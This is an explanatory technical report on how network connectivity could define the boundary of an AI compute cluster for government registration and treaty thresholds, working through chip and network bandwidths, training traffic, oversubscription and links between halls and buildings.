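# Network connectivity as the boundary of a single AI compute cluster

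## Why a capacity threshold needs a boundary

An AI compute cluster is a set of computers that can work together on one job, such as training a large language model. Orders, bills and draft treaties would require owners of large clusters to register them or report on them. These rules usually apply only above a threshold, which may be set in arithmetic operations per second or in electric power. Either measure requires adding up the figures for individual machines, so the rule must state which machines to count together. One proposal uses network connectivity, counting two machines as part of the same cluster if a fast enough network joins them, directly or through other machines.

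### From chip to campus

The smallest unit is the AI chip, a processor that performs the multiplications and additions of machine learning in very large batches. Analysts often express the capacity of other hardware in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100, a chip announced in 2022. A server is one computer in its own case, and a standard H100 server holds eight chips. Servers stand in racks, tall metal cabinets with shared power and cooling. In newer products, the distinction between server and rack is less clear. According to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps online notes on supercomputer hardware, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips in 18 trays, with switches in the same rack that connect them all. Engineers call this very fast, short-range network a scale-up network, and they call the network that joins servers or racks a scale-out network.

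Racks fill a data hall. *Data Hall*, by the data center operator Stream Data Centers, defines the term as a secure, fully walled space within a data center. Customers who want privacy can lease an entire hall. A building can contain several halls, and a campus is several buildings on one continuous piece of land.

The term "data center" has no fixed scale. IEEE's reference page *Data Center* applies it to anything from a single server room in an office building to a campus of hundreds of thousands of square meters. A rule that adds up the machines "in a data center" without defining the term could therefore mean one room or the whole campus.

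### What registration and reporting are for

Some reporting rules are meant to show a government who could train a powerful AI model, and where. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of clusters above the threshold, including any they planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days.

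The bureau said it wanted to know how many American companies were developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, and how many planned to or had the hardware to do so. With that information, the government could judge whether the defense industry would have access to such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough to use, and what to prepare for if adversaries obtained similar ones. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds.

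Limits on AI development are a second reason to track clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states postpone the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. A related draft treaty, whose definitions appear in *Article II* on the website If Anyone Builds It, includes "chip-use verification", meaning methods for telling permitted from prohibited activity on particular chips. Inspectors can apply these methods only to chips they know about, so the draft sets a very low threshold, covering anything with more than 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of about two ordinary servers.

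Other proposals would make data centers report information that has little to do with what their chips compute. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes another bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, which would require operators to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and what costs might pass to utility customers. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

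The right boundary for a capacity threshold depends on the rule's purpose. Four data halls draw the same power from the grid whether or not a cable connects them, so a rule about electricity bills can ignore the network. But a rule about training must account for the network, because halls that exchange no data cannot train one model together.

### Counting operations

Capacity is usually measured in arithmetic operations per second (OP/s). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, a step called a "multiply-accumulate". The proposal in the Federal Register follows industry convention and counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

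A chip can perform more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. Lockwood lists the H100's theoretical maximum as 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,978.9 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Each figure doubles with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros when they fill half the positions in a set pattern. Data sheets often print the sparse figure because it is the largest. Real work seldom reaches these peak rates, but a regulator can calculate them from a count of chips.

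### Bandwidth, latency and the units that confuse them

The bandwidth and latency of a connection affect whether distant chips can train a model together, since the chips must repeatedly exchange results and may have to wait for them. O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth* defines bandwidth as the maximum throughput of a communication path, and latency as the time between a source sending a packet and the destination receiving it. An operator can buy more bandwidth by laying more fiber or sending more colors of light down the same strand, but cannot reduce latency below the time light takes to travel through the fiber. Light in fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each kilometer of cable adds 5 microseconds in each direction, and the trip from New York to San Francisco takes at least 21 milliseconds.

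Bandwidth figures are easy to misread because network engineers state speeds in bits per second, while makers of chips and memory tend to use bytes, which are eight bits each. In O'Reilly's example, a 10-megabyte file takes 80 seconds to send over a link of 1 megabit per second, but a reader who confused the two units would expect 10. The abbreviations differ only by a capital letter, with Gb for gigabits and GB for gigabytes. A cutoff of 100 Gbit/s equals 12.5 GB/s.

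Most data links carry traffic both ways at once, so a seller may also quote either the bandwidth in one direction or the sum of the two. NVLink, which connects an H100 to its neighbors in the same server, has 18 links per chip, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction (NVIDIA, 2022). That makes 450 GB/s one way, but NVIDIA's headline figure is 900 GB/s of "total" bandwidth, which a separate NVIDIA page labels "bidirectional". Network card speeds are quoted one way, so a 400 Gbit/s card can send 400 and receive 400 at the same time. Measured one way in gigabits, the chip's link to its neighbors is nine times as fast as its link to the outside (3,600 Gbit/s against 400), but comparing the quoted figures of 900 and 400 would suggest that it is only a little over twice as fast.

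Confusing one-way and two-way link speeds could change a legal result. Suppose a rule counts two machines as connected if the link between them carries more than 300 Gbit/s. A link that carries 200 Gbit/s each way is below the cutoff if only one direction counts, but above it if both are added together, for a total of 400 Gbit/s. If the rule doesn't specify which measure to use, whoever fills in the form can choose.

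### A model campus

Suppose a campus has four data halls, A to D, and each hall holds 30,000 H100-class chips. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip, the figure that If Anyone Builds It uses to define an H100-equivalent, one hall has a capacity of

30,000 × 990 × 10^12 = 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s.

The threshold is 10^20 OP/s, as in the American order and proposal. It takes about 101,000 of these chips to reach it.

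| Halls counted together | Chips | 16-bit OP/s | 8-bit OP/s | 8-bit OP/s with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30,000 | 2.97 × 10^19 | 5.94 × 10^19 | 1.19 × 10^20 |
| Two | 60,000 | 5.94 × 10^19 | 1.19 × 10^20 | 2.38 × 10^20 |
| Three | 90,000 | 8.91 × 10^19 | 1.78 × 10^20 | 3.56 × 10^20 |
| Four | 120,000 | 1.19 × 10^20 | 2.38 × 10^20 | 4.75 × 10^20 |

On the 16-bit count, the campus crosses the threshold only if the rule treats all four halls as one cluster. If it leaves out even one hall, the other three total 8.91 × 10^19 and the owner has nothing to report, even though the chips, the electricity and the work are the same.

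The same reasoning holds for any site. Suppose a rule divides a site into clusters and covers the site if the largest cluster's capacity exceeds a threshold T. If the site's total capacity is less than T, the site isn't covered wherever the boundaries are drawn. If a single hall exceeds T, the site is covered under any boundary that keeps halls whole. Between those extremes, coverage depends on the boundary. Even at a site far above the threshold, the boundary affects what goes into the register, because the 2023 order asked for the computing power of each cluster, and a narrower boundary turns one large entry into several smaller ones.

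The result also depends heavily on how operations are counted. In the 8-bit columns, two halls are enough to reach the threshold, or one if sparsity is included. The Federal Register proposal excludes sparsity, but it refers only to "integer or floating-point operations" and does not specify the number of bits. An official who took its phrase "theoretical maximum" literally could use the 8-bit rate. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of large AI clusters, uses a similar method. It multiplies the number of chips by the highest non-sparse rate available at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

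The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It removes most of the ambiguity by weighting operations by their bit length. Its measure, Total Processing Performance, is twice the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions and without sparsity, times the bit length of the numbers multiplied. For the H100 this gives 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations of half the length. The model campus uses 16-bit operations without sparsity, so that one chip is one H100-equivalent.

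Thresholds in megawatts have the same problem. An H100 draws at most 700 watts by Lockwood's figures, so the chips draw up to 21 megawatts in one hall and 84 across the campus, not counting cooling and other equipment. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, uses a threshold of 20 megawatts, which each hall exceeds by itself. The campus as a whole is well over the 50 megawatts in the Barragán bill, but a single hall would reach that level only if its other equipment drew more power than its chips.

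### Four tests and two errors

Rules and databases use four kinds of test to set the boundary of a cluster. A connection test groups machines if a network above a stated speed joins them. A place test groups machines in the same building or on the same site; Epoch AI, for example, records clusters on "a continuous campus without significant physical separation". An ownership test groups machines that one company, or a group of companies under common control, owns or operates. A function test groups machines if they can run one job together.

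Legal texts tend to combine these criteria. The order in the Federal Register required both a fast connection and a single data center. The U.S. Senate bill requires that the sites touch or otherwise connect, and that the same entity or its affiliates own or operate them. *If Anyone Builds It* lists alternatives instead, so chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if enough bandwidth connects their servers, or if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together". Clusters get smaller with each added requirement and larger with each added alternative.

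The tests can easily disagree on the model campus. Suppose one company owns all four halls, a fast network joins A to B, another joins C to D, and only a slow office line connects the two pairs. Under a connection test, the campus has two clusters of 5.94 × 10^19 OP/s, both below the threshold. Under a location test or an ownership test, it has one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s. Whether the four halls could run one job depends on the job and on how well its software handles the slow line.

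A badly drawn boundary can split one cluster into several or merge several into one. If the four halls train a single model together but the rule treats each hall as a separate cluster, a site with 120,000 chips never appears in the register. If four competing companies each rent a hall and share only the land and the power supply, a place test still counts the site as one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s. None of the companies could use all of that capacity, and it is unclear which of them should report it.

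The harm from each error depends on what the rule requires above the threshold. If it requires a report, merging does fairly little harm. The bureau estimated the burden of its proposal at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or a little over 330 hours each if there were 15 of them, which is small for a company with tens of thousands of H100s. Merging does far more harm under a rule like the Senate bill, where meeting the definition would stop an owner from building or upgrading at all. Splitting is harmful whatever the rule requires. It is also harder to notice, because the owner of a site that a narrow boundary has split files no report and has no reason to point out the error, while an owner wrongly merged with the neighbors has every reason to complain and produce the wiring plans.

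## The networks inside an AI cluster

A chip in a large AI cluster can send data over several networks. The scale-up network carries it to neighboring chips, and the scale-out network carries it to other servers and racks. Separate networks carry stored files, maintenance commands and traffic to the outside world. Each network joins a different set of machines, so if a rule defines a cluster by its connections, the result depends on which networks the rule counts.

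### The scale-up network

A scale-up network lets a chip read and write other chips' memory almost as if it were its own. AMD says the 72 chips in its Helios rack, each with 432 GB of memory, form a single pool of 31 TB. Software can spread a model that is too big for one chip across all 72.

NVIDIA's scale-up network, NVLink, joins eight chips in a standard H100 server and 72 in a rack of Rubin, the generation NVIDIA describes as in full production. Switches inside the rack connect every chip to every other at full speed. The network usually ends at the rack because it runs on copper cable, and at these speeds an electrical signal fades within a few meters.

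Google's equivalent, the inter-chip interconnect, reaches much further. It links TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. In Ironwood, the 2025 generation, copper joins the 64 chips within a rack and optical fiber joins the racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025*. One such network, which Google calls a pod, holds 9,216 chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. At 64 chips per rack, that is 144 racks.

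*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the 2026 generation's two chips, which use different network layouts. The training chip, TPU 8t, comes in pods of 9,600 arranged as a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects only to its neighbors and the two ends of every row are joined. Data for a distant chip has to hop through the chips in between. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around each ring, so the longest trip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. TPU 8i, built mainly for running finished models, uses a layout called Boardfly that cuts the longest trip to seven hops. Four chips make a board, eight boards make a group, and 36 groups make a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. A register would need to specify whether to report total or active chips.

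Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells its Trainium3 chips in units called UltraServers. AWS says the larger version has up to 144 chips. According to AWS documentation, the smaller one joins 64 chips in four servers of 16. A rule that counted servers would have to define "server", because a single UltraServer can contain four of them.

NVLink and Google's interconnect are proprietary, but several companies support an open standard called UALink. AMD's Helios uses UALink, although the first racks will send its traffic over Ethernet, the standard technology for ordinary computer networks. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover* attributes this to a lack of finished UALink switches. Because Ethernet can now carry scale-up traffic too, a rule can't identify the scale-up network by its technology.

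### The scale-out network

Data bound for a chip in another rack usually leaves the server through a network card. In a typical eight-chip server from Supermicro, each chip has its own 400 Gbit/s card. The cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one card place data directly in another machine's memory without the main processor handling each packet. The two dominant technologies are InfiniBand, which was designed for supercomputers, and RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which brings RDMA to Ethernet.

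The cards connect to a "leaf" switch, often one for each rack, and the leaf switches connect to "spine" switches above them. When every layer has as much bandwidth going up as coming in from below, engineers call the layout a fat tree, or more generally a Clos network. Its maximum size depends on how many ports each switch has. Suppose a switch has k ports and a leaf uses half of them for chips and half for spines. Each spine can reach k leaves, and each leaf serves k/2 chips, so

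two layers join k × k/2 = k²/2 chips, and three layers join k³/4.

The cluster in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) uses switches with 32 ports facing up and 32 facing down, so k is 64. At one port per chip, two layers of these switches could join 2,048 chips and three layers could join 65,536, so a hall with 30,000 chips would need three layers.

Google's new scale-out network, Virgo, connects more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips with only two layers of switches. A plain two-layer fat tree of that size would need switches with about 520 ports. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Virgo uses switches with unusually many ports and divides the network into several parallel planes. In such designs, a chip typically has several slower links, one to each plane, instead of one fast link.

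Some operators use fewer switches by wiring the cluster in "rails". The first chip in every server connects to one set of switches, the second chip to another set, and so on. In the strictest version, called rail-only, no switch joins one rail to another, so data going from chip 1 in one server to chip 2 in another must cross a scale-up network. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a working rail-only cluster, which is slightly slower than a full Clos network unless the software avoids traffic between rails. An inspector who traced only the switches and cables of an eight-rail cluster would find eight separate networks, because the paths that join the rails into a single cluster run through the servers.

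### Bandwidth per chip

The table converts makers' figures to gigabits per second in one direction.

| Chip | Chips in one scale-up network | Scale-up, Gbit/s per chip | Scale-out, Gbit/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022, for comparison) | 8 | 3,600 | 400 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (GB300 rack) | 72 | 7,200 | 800 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 72 | 12,000 | 1,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | about 4,300 | 400 |
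| AMD MI455X (Helios rack) | 72 | 14,400 | 2,400 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 9,600 | 350 or 700 (estimate) |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 9,600 | – |
| AWS Trainium3 | 144 | 8,000 to 10,240 | – |

The Next Web reports that AMD planned to ship engineering samples of the MI455X in the second half of 2026 and begin mass production in the second quarter of 2027. The TPU 8t scale-out figure is calculated from Virgo's total bandwidth using a formula explained below.

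Several of these numbers are uncertain. NVIDIA lists Rubin's NVLink at 3,600 GB/s on a page marked preliminary, but its product page now gives 3 TB/s. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report from November 2026, records the reduction and an increase in the rack's ordinary networking from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. For Trainium3, the AWS product page gives 2 TB/s per chip and the AWS technical documentation gives 2.56, but neither specifies whether its figure is one-way or a two-way total. The table assumes both are two-way totals. It makes the same assumption about the 19.2 terabits per second that XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* gives for both new TPUs, because Google labeled the previous generation's bandwidth "bidirectional". If these figures are one-way, the entries should double.

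Even specialists mix up bits and bytes. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists Rubin's network card at "1.6 TB/s". NVIDIA's original total of 28.8 TB/s for 72 chips equals 1.6 terabits per second per chip in each direction, so the article's figure is eight times too high.

A chip's total connection speed also differs from the speed of each link. The MI455X gets its 14,400 Gbit/s from 36 links of 400 Gbit/s each, while a single NVLink link on the H100 carries 200 Gbit/s. If a rule set a cutoff of 300 Gbit/s per link, the H100's network card would meet it, but its NVLink connection, which is much faster overall, would not.

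### Which training traffic uses which network

Training a large model on thousands of chips means dividing the work, and engineers combine several ways of doing so.

- **Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside each layer of the model. Every chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips must add their parts together before the next layer can start.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain many smaller networks called experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) goes to only a few experts. These sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel out and back.
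- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. A group passes its output to the next one, like stations on an assembly line.
- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to learn from. At the end of every training step, the copies average their gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters that each has worked out.

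A calculation with round numbers shows how much the traffic differs. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters in 128 layers, and each token passes between layers as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each. One copy of the model fills 128 H100s, arranged as a pipeline of 16 eight-chip servers with eight layers each, and handles 131,072 tokens per step.

The output of one layer is then 131,072 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or 4.3 GB. In the usual form of tensor parallelism, the eight chips in a server add up arrays of this size four times per layer, twice on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass. With an efficient method, each chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times the array's size to add it across n chips, which is 7.5 GB here. Over eight layers with four additions each, each chip sends 240 GB.

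For data parallelism, each chip holds gradients for 400 billion ÷ 128 = 3.1 billion parameters, or 6.25 GB. To average them over many copies, each chip sends about twice that. Pipeline traffic is 4.3 GB in each direction between neighboring servers, shared among eight chips.

| Traffic | Sent per chip per step | Time on NVLink (3,600 Gbit/s) | Time on a network card (400 Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
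| Tensor | 240 GB | 0.5 s | 4.8 s |
| Data | 12.5 GB | 0.03 s | 0.25 s |
| Pipeline | 1.1 GB | 0.002 s | 0.02 s |

The arithmetic takes about 6 seconds per step if the chips run at 40% of their peak rate. Tensor traffic adds less than a tenth to that time over NVLink, but would add more than three quarters over the network cards. The software can hide little of this delay because the next layer can't begin until the sums are done. This is why engineers keep tensor parallelism inside one server or rack.

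They disagree more about the outer layers. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) follows what it calls the standard rule for Clos networks, which keeps tensor and expert traffic closest together, then data, then pipeline. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta instead keeps each copy of the model inside one building or one zone of a building and uses the long links between buildings for data parallelism, because that traffic tolerates delay better. Pipeline traffic is smaller, but a late delivery can leave the next stage idle. Either way, the traffic that crosses the longest distance is a small fraction of what the chips exchange with their neighbors, so a link far slower than NVLink can still connect the chips in a single training run.

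Most pairs of chips in a training run never communicate directly. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites an analysis of training a 175-billion-parameter model in which 99% of pairs carried no traffic. A connection test that checked only for data passing directly between two chips would find none for nearly all pairs, even during a run, so the test has to follow chains of connections from one chip to the next.

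### Oversubscription and bisection bandwidth

A full fat tree is expensive, so operators often install less bandwidth in the upper layers. The oversubscription ratio of a switch layer is

R = total bandwidth entering from below ÷ total bandwidth leaving upward.

A ratio of 1:1 means every chip can send upward at full speed at the same time. At 7:1, each chip gets a seventh of its normal bandwidth when all of them send at once. Writers sometimes write 7:1 as 1:7.

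Bisection bandwidth describes the whole network. Divide the machines into two equal halves, add up the bandwidth of all the links that cross between them, and choose the division that makes this sum smallest. For N chips with b Gbit/s each, a full fat tree gives

B = (N/2) × b,

since every chip in one half can send to a partner in the other half at full speed. If the top layer has an oversubscription ratio of R, the weakest cut runs between the groups of chips below that layer, and B falls to (N/2) × b/R.

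In the model campus, one hall has 30,000 chips with 400 Gbit/s cards. At full bandwidth,

B = 15,000 × 400 = 6,000,000 Gbit/s, or 6 petabits per second.

Now suppose the hall consists of ten groups of 3,000 chips, with full bandwidth inside each group and 7:1 oversubscription above. Each group can send 3,000 × 400 ÷ 7 = 171,000 Gbit/s upward. With five groups on each side of the cut,

B = 5 × 171,000 = 857,000 Gbit/s, or 0.86 petabits per second.

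Each chip's share of the bandwidth across the cut drops from 400 to 57 Gbit/s. The operator saves money by installing fewer cables, so each cable can still run at 400 Gbit/s. A link-speed cutoff therefore gives the same result for both versions of the hall.

Either version could train one model. In the earlier example, data parallelism needs 12.5 GB per chip per step. At 57 Gbit/s that takes 1.75 seconds, even if all of it crosses the top layer at once, and much of the transfer can overlap with the 6 seconds of arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta cluster with eight groups of 3,072 chips, each group with full bisection bandwidth, joined by a layer with 7:1 oversubscription. Pretraining used up to 16,000 of the 24,000 chips, more than five groups hold, so the largest runs must have sent data across the oversubscribed layer. Meta designed its software to send as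 little as possible across it.

The formula also gives the estimate for TPU 8t. Google says that Virgo has up to 47 petabits per second of bisection bandwidth for 134,000 chips. Dividing by half the number of chips, 67,000, gives about 700 Gbit/s per chip, or 350 Gbit/s if Google's figure counts both directions.

### Storage, management and outside connections

Machines in a cluster also share networks that carry no gradients. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the reference design for its DGX SuperPOD clusters, lists four networks, including the compute fabric, which is the scale-out network described above. The storage fabric brings in training data and saves checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model. An in-band management network lets administrators run jobs and log in, and an out-of-band network lets them restart or repair a machine that has stopped responding. In this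 design, the two management networks share physical Ethernet equipment. Another NVIDIA design, for GB200 racks, has a separate part for "customer edge connectivity", which links the cluster to the customer's wider network.

Some of these networks are fast. The Supermicro server has a card with two 200 Gbit/s ports for storage and management, in addition to its eight 400 Gbit/s cards for training. The AMD-based cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* keeps its storage and training networks physically separate so that saving files doesn't interfere with training, but any server can still reach storage at about 200 Gbit/s. Two clusters that read from the same storage system but had no training link between them would therefore pass a connection test set at 100 Gbit/s.

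Storage networks can be fast enough to join two clusters for training, so their different purpose is not enough reason to exempt them. An eight-chip server with 200 Gbit/s of storage bandwidth has 25 Gbit/s per chip. Sending the 12.5 GB of data-parallel traffic from the earlier example at that speed takes 4 seconds, which is still less than the 6 seconds of computing. The operator would have to accept slower training and share the bandwidth with file transfers.

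### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch reads the address on each packet and forwards it. An optical circuit switch steers the light from one fiber into another without reading the packets, typically using tiny movable mirrors, and leaves the path in place until someone changes it. Operators can therefore use software to change which racks are connected to each other, without touching a cable.

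Google uses these switches between the racks of a TPU pod. They can divide a 9,600-chip pod into slices of any size or shape, as ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference in 2026. They also help with repairs. When a chip fails, the system replaces it with a spare, reloads the last checkpoint and continues.

The topology that a connection test examines can therefore change between inspections. With the same cabling, a pod might be a single 9,600-chip machine on Monday and several dozen small ones on Tuesday. If a rule counts only the paths that exist at a given moment, an operator could be above the threshold one day and below it the next. A rule that counts every path the switches could make would always treat the pod as one cluster, even when its slices work on unrelated jobs.

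Electronic networks allow something similar. According to AMD, operators can subdivide the scale-up network in a Helios rack to isolate groups of chips, so that several customers can share the rack securely. The rule would have to specify whether such a software barrier counts as a disconnection.

### What each layer would mean as a boundary

A test that counted only scale-up networks would treat the model campus as 15,000 separate eight-chip servers, each with a capacity of 7.9 × 10^15 OP/s, less than one ten-thousandth of the 10^20 threshold. Newer racks have much more capacity, but NVIDIA rates a Rubin rack at 2.88 × 10^17 OP/s on 16-bit numbers, so reaching the threshold would still take about 347 of them. But a scale-up test would work well enough at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, since one Rubin rack is worth about 290 even on the 16-bit count.

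The same test would give a different result for Google's hardware. A TPU 8t chip can perform up to 12.6 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so a pod of 9,600 chips can reach 1.2 × 10^20 and could cross the threshold alone. An NVIDIA rack reaches only 2.5 × 10^18 on the corresponding figure for training. A company with 100,000 Rubin chips in a single hall would have nothing to report, because NVIDIA ends the scale-up network at the rack.

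Counting the scale-out network gives a boundary closer to what people usually mean by a cluster. Each hall on the model campus would be one cluster, below the threshold, if its network stopped at the wall. But scale-out networks often extend beyond one hall. Meta's design in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* has one layer of switches each for the rack, zone and building, then joins nearby buildings into the same RoCE network. Meta can add buildings over time. If the model campus were wired this way, its four halls would form one cluster, above the threshold. Software can also span more than one network. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google can now use more than a million TPUs in one training cluster, over seven times as many as a Virgo network joins.

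If a test counted every network, at any speed, a cluster would have no natural boundary. Storage networks would join separate training clusters, the management network would add the administrators' office computers, and the outside connection would add the rest of the internet. A minimum speed would exclude the slowest links but not the fast storage networks. Lawmakers could instead count only networks that carry training traffic, but these aren't always separate from the rest. Before Virgo, Google used its general data center network for scale-out, according to ServeTheHome, so even this narrower test could have grouped TPU pods with the ordinary servers that shared their switches.

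## Links between halls, buildings and campuses

A scale-out network can extend from one data hall to the next, to other buildings and even to other cities. As it gets longer, the type of cable changes, the delay grows and the switches need more memory. These changes happen at different distances, and few of them match the edge of a hall, building or campus, so they don't give lawmakers one obvious place to put the boundary of a cluster.

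### Copper and fiber

Copper cable is the cheapest way to connect two machines, but its wires radiate fast signals like antennas, which limits its length. NVIDIA's *DACs, ACCs, AOCs, and Transceiver Interconnects* gives a maximum of less than 5 meters. Faster signals fade over shorter distances, and *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) puts scale-up links at well below 2 meters when each lane, one of the parallel channels in a link, carries 200 Gbit/s.

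Longer links use optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end that turns electrical signals into light and back. Multimode fiber has a wide core, which makes lasers easy to align and transceivers cheap. But light takes many paths through that core, so the pulses blur after 50 to 100 meters. Single-mode fiber has a core so narrow that light follows a single path. In NVIDIA's 2024 list, single-mode links reach 2 kilometers at 800 Gbit/s, 10 kilometers at 400 Gbit/s, and 40 kilometers at 100 Gbit/s.

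Over longer distances, operators use coherent optics, which encode data in the phase of the light as well as its brightness. Slides from Cisco (2025) include standards for coherent links of 400 and 800 Gbit/s over 120 kilometers. In the slides, campus links span up to 10 kilometers, and links between data centers span 100 to more than 3,000 kilometers.

*ACOS* (2026), a paper on cheaper optical switches, lists prices for 800 Gbit/s transceivers. Each link needs two.

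| Reach | One transceiver | Both ends of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | $650 | $1,300 |
| 500 m | $850 | $1,700 |
| 2 km | $1,100–1,200 | $2,200–2,400 |

These differences are small next to the price of the chips. In the model campus, each of the 30,000 chips in one hall can send 400 Gbit/s, for a total of 12 petabits per second (Pbit/s). Carrying all of that to another building would take 15,000 links of 800 Gbit/s. The transceivers would cost $7.5 million to $10.5 million more if the building were 2 kilometers away instead of 500 meters. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana cost $39.3 billion for 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about $48,000 each. At that price the hall would cost $1.4 billion, so the longer reach would add less than 1%.

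The fiber can be a bigger obstacle. In NVIDIA's 500-meter design for 800 Gbit/s, each of the eight channels has its own strand in each direction, so a link needs 16 strands. The 2-kilometer design sends four colors of light down each strand and needs only four strands per link. The hall's 15,000 links would take 240,000 strands in the first design and 60,000 in the second, all of which must fit in the ducts between the buildings. With 4.5:1 oversubscription, the second design would need about 13,300 strands.

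Existing ducts may not have room for more fiber. Converge Digest reports that Meta built a cluster of 129,000 H100s in five adjacent data centers that already housed other work. Meta emptied the buildings, dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled the network's capacity.

### Delay and switch memory

Light takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of optical fiber, so the delay between buildings 2 kilometers apart is 10 microseconds each way. This is tiny compared with a training step of several seconds, but it causes more trouble in the switches.

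Training networks that use RDMA slow down badly when packets go missing, so many operators try to make them lossless. When a switch's memory starts to fill, it sends a signal telling the sender to pause. The signal takes time to travel back, and data already in the fiber keeps arriving. The switch needs enough spare memory, or buffer, to hold everything that arrives during one round trip:

buffer = link speed × 2 × distance × 5 microseconds per kilometer.

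For a 400 Gbit/s link, this gives:

| Distance | Round trip | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 microsecond | 0.05 MB |
| 2 km | 20 microseconds | 1 MB |
| 10 km | 100 microseconds | 5 MB |
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 50 MB |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 500 MB |

*Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of about 500 MB for the last case, and says that this is more than ordinary switches have. A large switch that handles 51.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s) would need 6.4 GB of buffer memory if all its links were 100 kilometers long. "Deep-buffer" switches solve this by adding separate memory, but they cost more per port and use more power.

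Scazzariello and colleagues simulated the effect of too little buffer memory on traffic between two data centers, each with 32 chips, with a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds. A 250 MB transfer from one site reached the other while eight chips there were exchanging 4 GB among themselves. The local traffic blocked the port, the buffer overflowed and about 91% of the incoming packets were lost. The sender took so long to learn of the loss and resend the data that the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of about 20.

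RDMA needs low packet loss as well as a large buffer. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) estimates that long-distance RDMA requires 10 to 100 times less packet loss than a shared long-distance network normally has. TCP, the standard protocol for internet traffic, tolerates lost packets much better. The quoted speed of a long link can therefore overstate how much training data it carries, especially if the operator shares the fiber with other traffic.

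Training over long distances is still possible. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96% of single-site speed.

### Halls, buildings, fences and cities

A hall often marks a boundary in the power supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of five Meta buildings with four halls each. Every hall has its own three main electrical switchboards, so a power failure in one hall need not affect the next. But the training network extends across all 20 halls.

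Meta's earlier network for more than 100,000 chips is no more oversubscribed between buildings than between the zones of a single building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratio as 2.8:1 in both cases. If each chip has a 400 Gbit/s network card, as in a standard H100 server, its share is 143 Gbit/s for traffic leaving its zone, whether to the same building or another one.

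Si and colleagues report that, compared with two chips in the same rack, delay is 7 times as long between racks in a zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Delay between buildings is therefore only double that between zones, and the largest proportional increase is between racks. A boundary based on that increase would go around a single rack, which is far too small to reach a threshold of 10^20 OP/s.

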